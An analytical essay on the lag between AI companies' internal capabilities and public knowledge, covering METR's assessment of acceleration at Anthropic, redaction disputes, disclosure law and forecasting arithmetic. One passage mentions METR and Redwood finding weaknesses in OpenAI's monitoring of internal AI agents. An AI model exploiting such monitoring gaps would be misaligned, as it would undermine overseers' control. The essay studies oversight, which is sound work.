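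OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model of 2026 is harder to date. In September the company said the model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) then presented 722 manuscripts by the same model. Outsiders can check a proof without using the model, but a collection of successes is poor evidence of how often the model fails, and a manuscript's date shows only that the ability existed by then.

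| System | What the lag runs from | What outsiders then got | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | The model | About 7 months |
| Reasoning work behind o1 | First press reports of the project | A preview of the model | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model | The Olympiad | The result and proofs | Days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Start of internal use | Test results | About 1 month |
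| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training | A description | About 1 month |
| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | Unclear | Manuscripts | Unclear |

The first two lags in the last column end with a model that people could use, while the later ones end with an announcement, so the column doesn't by itself show that the companies have become much more open. Model 2's lag would be longer if it were measured to release, and the model may never be released.

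The list also leaves out anything a company trained and never mentioned. The Indian Express reports that METR's list of Anthropic's unreleased models also included one called "Unreleased 2022", so some outsiders may have waited four years to hear of it. *Time* magazine had reported in 2024 that Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back; if this is the same model, the wait was shorter. An average of the known lags is probably too low, because the longest ones have not ended yet.

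### Why companies withhold, and why they reveal

A company that has built a good research assistant has a reason to keep it from rivals, who could use it to catch up. Acharya and Delaney give the example of Google, whose engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he wrote that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

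The second half of his argument is about safety, and it could be right even though it supports what the company would want to do anyway. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, releasing it helps criminals as well as programmers. Acharya and Delaney suggest using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms get the model first and fix the flaws it finds. Safety work also causes some delays. OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer, which would account for most of the seven-month delay.

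Companies that keep a capability secret from forecasters may not be able to keep it from spies. A released model is already months old, so a foreign government has more reason to steal an unreleased one. RAND grades the security of AI companies from 1, enough to stop a hobbyist, to 5, enough to stop the most capable states. When Acharya and Delaney wrote, Google claimed only level 2 for Gemini 2.5. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how its researchers design models. The public learned of the break-in from the New York Times the following year.

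The main pressure to disclose sooner is commercial. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Investors add to this pressure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR examined Anthropic's data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Researchers also want recognition for their work, and a company that never lets them publish will find them harder to hire. Laws now force some disclosure as well. California, for example, requires companies to report to the state on the risks of models they use internally.

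These pressures apply mostly to good news. A company gains from announcing a gold medal but has little reason to announce that an expensive idea didn't work. Shlegeris gives the example of some outsiders who expected enormous gains from simply scaling up a kind of trial-and-error training on long tasks. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that this would not be enough. Outsiders who didn't know this would have expected advanced AI too soon, so secrecy doesn't always make them too sceptical.

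### How publication habits changed

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. OpenAI described the design and size of GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 but withheld the largest version from outsiders until November because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news.

People could pay to use GPT-4 on the day OpenAI announced it, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, its training data, the training method and the computing power used. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly in the past.

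Google DeepMind published more than OpenAI for some time after that. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Outsiders would therefore wait at least six months for those papers, in addition to the time taken to write them up.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure changes in how much AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses where its training data came from. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies were least open about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

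The fall from 58 to 40 is partly due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also covers each company's flagship model, so a company could score 100 for describing the model it sells while keeping a far better one to itself. The index therefore shows how much outsiders know about released models, but not how far those models lag behind the best internal ones.

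### How far behind are outsiders overall?

Few people have tried to estimate the whole lag. Shlegeris imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise know some months from now. He asks how far ahead the ball would have to show for the two to be equally useful for his goal of making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months, and he says the company employees he asked gave similar answers.

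This measures how useful early knowledge would be to Shlegeris, so it can be shorter than the time outsiders wait for a model. Much of what employees learn early makes little difference to his work, and they have to wait like everyone else for news of their competitors. ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI's employees, and the quality of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 surprised employees of American companies generally. Shlegeris also talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours that most people don't, so a professor who relies on published papers would probably gain more from working at a company than he would.

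People who follow the companies often assume that internal models are about six months ahead of released ones. Nobody seems to have measured this, and others who follow them just as closely think six months is too long. The two estimates are compatible, because an insider may see a model six months before its release, while a well-connected outsider hears enough before then to lack only two or three months' worth of useful information.

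Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give some indirect evidence of how fast secrets spread. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Open-weight developers don't have access to the leading companies' private methods, so if those methods were both essential and kept secret, one would expect a much longer gap.

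The four-month estimate depends on a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it has at least a 5% chance of being better than the closed one, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months, according to *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which was higher than GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. In hacking and other cyber skills, open models are six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

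Open-weight developers often train their models on the answers of closed models, a shortcut called distillation. They can do this only once they have access to the closed model, so the four-month gap is better evidence that released abilities spread quickly than that secret ones do.

The history of o1 is stronger evidence. OpenAI released the preview without publishing its training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining its training method. The method stayed secret for at least fourteen months, from the first reports of Q* to the R1 paper, but outsiders had seen what it could do for only about the last four. People find something much easier to reproduce once they know that it is possible and roughly what it looks like.

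### Two older secrets

Governments often keep research secret for longer than fourteen months. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. In Cocks's method, the receiver multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product.

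GCHQ kept the work secret. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until December 1997, as Simon Singh recounts in *The Code Book* (1999).

| Discovery | GCHQ | Public rediscovery | GCHQ's disclosure |
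|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 |
| A practical method | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 |

The agency was six years ahead of public researchers with the idea and four years ahead with the method. It kept its work secret for more than twenty years, but for most of that time the only secret was that it had got there first. The same applies to forecasts of AI, because once a second company announces the same ability, it hardly matters whether the first ever admits to having had it. However, Diffie and Hellman needed little more than pen and paper, whereas building a rival to a leading language model requires a very expensive collection of chips. For that reason alone, an AI company's lead could last longer, particularly if its few serious rivals are keeping quiet too.

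Outsiders can sometimes infer that research is being done in secret when scientists stop publishing. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made in 1940, that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He found none, and saw that the best-known American and British researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

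Flerov was right that a programme existed, but he couldn't tell from missing papers how far it had got. (The Americans had no working reactor until that December.) Soviet spies were already supplying much better information, so his letter may not have changed much.

His inference worked because these physicists had published freely before they went silent. Suppose that silence is 95% likely if there is a secret programme and only 10% likely if there isn't. Then the silence should multiply the odds of a programme by 95/10, or 9.5. AI companies publish so little that silence might be 95% likely if they have made a breakthrough and 85% likely if they haven't, which multiplies the odds by only 1.1. These percentages are invented, but a missing paper from OpenAI is very weak evidence of a breakthrough now. The evidence would be stronger if a company that regularly published on some topic, or sold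 access to its best models, abruptly stopped.

### What a lag does to a forecast

Let C(t) be the best ability inside the companies at time t, on a scale such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, and let L be the disclosure lag. Outsiders see

V(t) = C(t − L)

If L is constant, the visible curve has the same shape as the true one and is simply late. If L changes, the rate of progress that outsiders see is

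dV/dt = C′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt)

where C′ is the true rate of progress at the time they are seeing. Suppose that the true rate is 15 points a year, and that the lag grows steadily from two months to five over one year. Then dL/dt is 3/12, or 0.25, and outsiders see 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 points of progress. Put another way, they start the year looking at the state of affairs two months earlier and end it looking at the state of affairs five months earlier, so in twelve months they have watched only nine months of progress.

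| Lag over the year | Progress outsiders see | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 months | 15 points | 15 points |
| Grows from 2 to 5 months | 11.25 points | 15 points |
| Shrinks from 5 to 2 months | 18.75 points | 15 points |

The last row matters as much as the second. If the lag fell from seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Mythos Preview over about three years, dL/dt was −6/36, and progress in that period looked about a sixth faster than it was. This figure is rough because the two lags have different starting points, as explained above. Sceptics can also appeal to the disclosure lag, because some of an apparent acceleration may come from companies announcing their work sooner.

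Companies also announce models one at a time, so the pace of progress outsiders see depends on when those announcements come. *Over eight months of progress in two* is named for the jump to Mythos Preview, and it acknowledges that Anthropic could easily have announced the model much earlier or later. If Anthropic had waited another two months, the same model would have represented eight months of progress in four, halving the apparent pace.

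The distortion has gone the other way in Anthropic's more recent models. The company had estimated from its released models that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's estimate, which included unreleased models, was 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty.

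To see how much a forecast date can move, suppose that an outsider at the end of 2026 sees progress of 15 points a year and calculates that some milestone will arrive at the end of 2050. The milestone must then be 24 × 15 = 360 points away. Here is what happens to the date if the outsider is wrong about what is going on inside the companies:

| What outsiders don't know | When the milestone arrives |
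|---|---|
| Nothing | End of 2050 |
| The companies are 5 months ahead | Mid-2050 |
| The true rate is already 30 points a year | End of 2038 |
| The true rate is 15 points a year now but doubles every two years | Mid-2033 |

If outsiders learn of private research with a constant lag of a few months, their forecasts should shift by only a few months. That can't explain why some people expect self-improving AI in 2027 while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 as their conditional median for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those dates are for different milestones, and even if they were for the same one, secrecy could explain the gap only if the companies were 23 years ahead of what they have shown. Surveys are a bigger source of stale information, since AI Impacts published its latest one 21 months after the researchers had answered it.

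A hidden acceleration is far more important, as the last two rows of the table show, but a steady lag can hide one only briefly. If the pace of progress doubles today and the lag stays at five months, outsiders will start to see the faster pace in five months. The companies would have to keep lengthening the lag to hide it for longer. If true progress rose to 30 points a year while the lag grew by half a month every month, outsiders would still see 30 × 0.5 = 15 points a year, the same as before.

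A lag that started at two months would have grown to 14 months after two years of this. With today's competition, some company would probably have released a better model long before then. But Shlegeris expects the pressure to release to weaken if one company's models speed up its research enough to put it well ahead. That company could use its best systems internally and sell something older, so outsiders would see steady progress while the company's internal progress was at its fastest.

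## How outsiders check what companies have built

A hidden acceleration would mislead forecasters far more than a steady delay, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders check whether its progress had sped up. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

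### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

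Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the records it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and figures on how efficient Anthropic's methods had become. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and put some topics off limits in interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself, so it was analysing test results that Anthropic had produced.

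| Question | METR's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast have Anthropic's index scores risen since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| How fast are its models improving overall, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Substantial |

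The overall figure of two is a judgement based on the interviews, internal records and scores. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted it, but some disagreed. Mowshowitz says the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more credible.

The 80% estimate of AI's share of the speed-up is the least certain of these numbers. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. But Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

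### How test scores become a rate of progress

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. About 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks go into it, most of them internal, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Both indexes use item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score is

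score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this curve to all the results at once gives every model a value of C, even if no two models took the same set of tests.

The analysts then plot ability against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a bend, in this case in October 2025. The acceleration is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it.

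METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 (a system card is the safety and test report that comes with a new model) because it includes unreleased models. An invented example shows why a few more models can matter so much. Suppose that progress before the bend was one point a month. One public model came out four months after the bend and scored 6.5 points above the level there, and another came out after eight months and scored 13.8 points above it. The best-fitting line from the bend has a slope of

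(4 × 6.5 + 8 × 13.8)/(4² + 8²) = 1.7

Now add an unreleased model that employees started using after eleven months, with a score 22.5 points above the bend:

(4 × 6.5 + 8 × 13.8 + 11 × 22.5)/(4² + 8² + 11²) = 1.9

The newest model has the most influence because it is furthest from the bend in the trend, but outsiders usually can't see the newest models. These models are also evidence against a single jump in ability, because after a jump, later models would improve at the old pace.

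The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters more as models approach full marks, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks. With a = 1, the formula converts the same gain in score into very different gains in ability:

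| Change in score | Change in ability |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 52.5% | 0.10 |
| From 95% to 97.5% | 0.72 |

A few more correct answers near the top of a test can look like a large gain in ability. An analyst who assumed a different curve relating scores to ability would estimate a smaller or larger gain from the same answers.

The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 figure overstates the acceleration.

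Even a perfect index would cover only well-specified tasks, whose results software can grade, such as finding the bug that makes a program fail its tests. It would not cover deciding which research project deserves next year's budget. But METR also saw evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

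### Why METR discounted the twelvefold claim

Anthropic employees said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They gave their answers by clicking on emoji in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress.

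Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that it doesn't speed up at all. The project then takes

0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54

of its original time, which makes it 1.8 times faster. A sincere "12 times" is therefore compatible with METR's estimate of about two. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But the experiments they used to skip were presumably the less promising ones.

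Survey results depend on the question. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. To pass, the company would have to be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely. By the same test, a twelvefold gain would mean that each employee with AI was worth twelve without it.

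Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that researchers more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. A common formula in economics gives a feel for the argument:

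research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here, s is the importance of code. If s is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If s is one fifth, output rises by only about half. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### The argument over the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely share its most general conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of progress in methods, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

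The missing material on bottlenecks is a particular loss, because without it readers can't find out what changed METR's view of them. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view had changed several times as more information arrived.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, he argued that helping others accelerate would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought the company had made the right trade-off but said it was still weighing the arguments.

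METR didn't endorse this reasoning. It said that, given how much is at stake, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Brinsa objects that Anthropic decides how much evidence the public sees, and when. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

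McCandlish has a reasonable case against publishing a description of what makes Anthropic's research faster, but a much weaker one against showing the same evidence to a second team of evaluators or, in private, to a legislative committee. If people with no ties to METR or Anthropic read the full report and reached the same conclusion, everyone else would have less need to trust METR alone.

METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

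It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like that its research is speeding up, but the finding also strengthens the case for regulation. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### What Anthropic had already told the public

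Anthropic had published a risk report in August, according to which AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

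METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But "roughly two", which METR suggested, would have given readers a better idea of what the company knew, because the measurement was too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will count its progress as dramatically accelerated once overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own work on research is plausibly the cause. When the estimate is about two and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a company can honestly say either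 that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

| Document (2026) | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version, August | Just under 2, possibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2 |
| Filing for the sale of shares, November | Threshold of 2 not yet met, but it may be "imminently" |

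The rows don't all measure the same thing. The August reports were about AI's effect on the company's research, while the system cards gave the trend in the company's index. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

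METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its review (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and had answer options that were too coarse. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

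In both reviews, the outside readers accepted the main conclusion but found that the company had presented the evidence in a way that favoured it. A member of the public could have spotted some problems with the February survey from the published report alone, but only someone who had seen both August versions could have spotted the gap between them.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk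 as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

These summaries cover the right models, but the public can't read them because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. They also report on catastrophic risk rather than the pace of research, so a company whose research had doubled in pace could correctly report that the risk was low, as METR agreed it was for Anthropic's July models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it isn't clear that this covers misleading statements about the pace of progress.

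Companies also write the frameworks that the law holds them to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which places no binding limits on internal use. Calvin also criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

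The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. The EU's AI Office can demand documents about the most powerful general-purpose models and test the models itself. The accompanying code of practice also calls for companies to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers can dispute how far it applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use. An audit under these rules would also examine how the company manages risk, so outsiders would learn about the rate of progress only incidentally.

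Financial law produced a more useful disclosure. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files an S-1, which describes its business and its risks. Investors can sue over material errors or omissions in it. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold appeared in its S-1, a few days before METR published its assessment. Warnings in these filings are often weak evidence because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, but this one was unusually specific, and METR's assessment soon supported it.

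### Evaluators who stay, and employees who talk

METR's team finished its work on 29 October, and its findings immediately began to go out of date. Three unreleased Anthropic models had finished training between July and October, so evaluators who are away for a few months can miss several models. Anthropic has since promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company continuously. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes McCandlish as saying that METR's study began well before this commitment and is separate from it, but shows why such evaluators are a good idea.

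Evaluators who stay at a company could see a new model when employees do and check whether the company had fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting systems in use, but METR hadn't verified this.

Embedding evaluators for longer doesn't solve the problem of redactions. Even with full access, evaluators who can't publish their findings help the company and perhaps a regulator, but do little for forecasters. Where evaluators work matters less than who pays them, whether the company can send them away, and whether they can publish an estimate the company dislikes. Anthropic set a good precedent by letting METR publish such an estimate. But it also dropped a check METR had planned, so a written agreement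 should specify which data the company can't withdraw.

Employees can see unreleased models without permission, but they may risk a lot by talking about them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing, expecting to lose his. OpenAI dropped the policy after Kelsey Piper exposed it in Vox.

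SB 53 protects employees who work on managing severe risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. These provisions don't cover an employee who tells a journalist that the latest model is much better than outsiders realise, and fast progress is neither illegal nor, by itself, a specific danger.

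Once a company has sold shares to the public, its staff can also report misleading statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which sometimes pays rewards. A company that told investors its research was progressing steadily while its own records showed a sharp acceleration might then have reason to fear such a report. For now, leaks are a poor way to measure progress. Press reports in 2023 about OpenAI's Q* project, for example, gave little idea of how much the method would matter.

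### Traces that companies can't easily hide

Data centres are hard to conceal, so analysts such as those at Epoch AI can estimate a company's computing power from satellite photographs, building permits and power supplies. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that draws one gigawatt can run about 700,000 chips. But outsiders can't see whether the company is using them to train a model, run experiments or answer customers.

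An observer who watched only training compute would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic altogether. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. To see what this implies, suppose that progress used to be 15 points a year, with half coming from extra computing power and half from everything else. (The even split is invented.)

| Source of progress | Before | After |
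|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Everything else | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Total | 15 points | 30 points |

If the total doubles while computing power contributes the same amount, everything else must contribute three times as much. Outsiders can photograph the computing hardware, but they would see no change. Computing power still helps set an upper limit on what a company can do, and a sudden rise would be worth knowing about. But regulators who use it as their main warning sign could miss acceleration that comes from other sources.

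Revenue measures whether customers find the released models useful. Todd calculated in May 2026 that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This looks like an acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, the total speeds up even if neither company does. Here is an invented pair that grow at a constant 3.5 and 10 times a year:

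| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1 times |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 428.75 | 1,000 | 1,428.75 | 6.4 times |

Revenue would also be slow to reflect a breakthrough that a company kept to itself, but discoveries might reflect it sooner. In a study listed on METR's website, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of findings in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for an acceleration. A company that used a secret model to find software flaws and reported them could show up in such records, but one that used it only to improve its own training methods would not.

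Outsiders can always test a model once it is public. According to the list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without company involvement, but worked in partnership with OpenAI on GPT-4.5 and with Anthropic on Claude 3.7. Independent tests need no redaction agreement, and other researchers can repeat them. But they are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even in public models.

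## How dates are calculated from measured progress

METR's measurements show how fast models are improving. To get a date from them, a forecaster usually chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past growth, decides what level counts as arrival, and calculates when the curve reaches that level. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can still get dates years apart, because several curves can fit the same data and the level that counts as arrival is a matter of judgment.

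### From 16 hours to a working year

Forecasters most often start from METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how METR times people with suitable expertise on a set of tasks and then has a model attempt the same ones. Success falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this form:

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

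If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target/present horizon)

In spring 2026, METR's chart showed a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Seven doublings would take about 28 months at four months each, or about 49 months at seven months each, METR's original estimate. Counting from April 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in August 2028 or May 2030.

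Nothing in the data makes a year the right target. Other choices give these dates:

| Target | Hours | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 167 | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| A working year | 2,000 | 7.0 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 10.3 | September 2029 | April 2032 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 12.3 | May 2030 | June 2033 |

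*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives a reason to choose the shortest of these, which is that most people's jobs involve little planning more than a month ahead. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues for something longer because a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. A career is almost 500 times as long as a month, but using it instead moves the date by only three years at the faster rate and five at the slower one.

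Requiring a higher success rate also makes the calculated date later. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, which is nine doublings short of a working year. The higher requirement adds eight months at the faster doubling rate.

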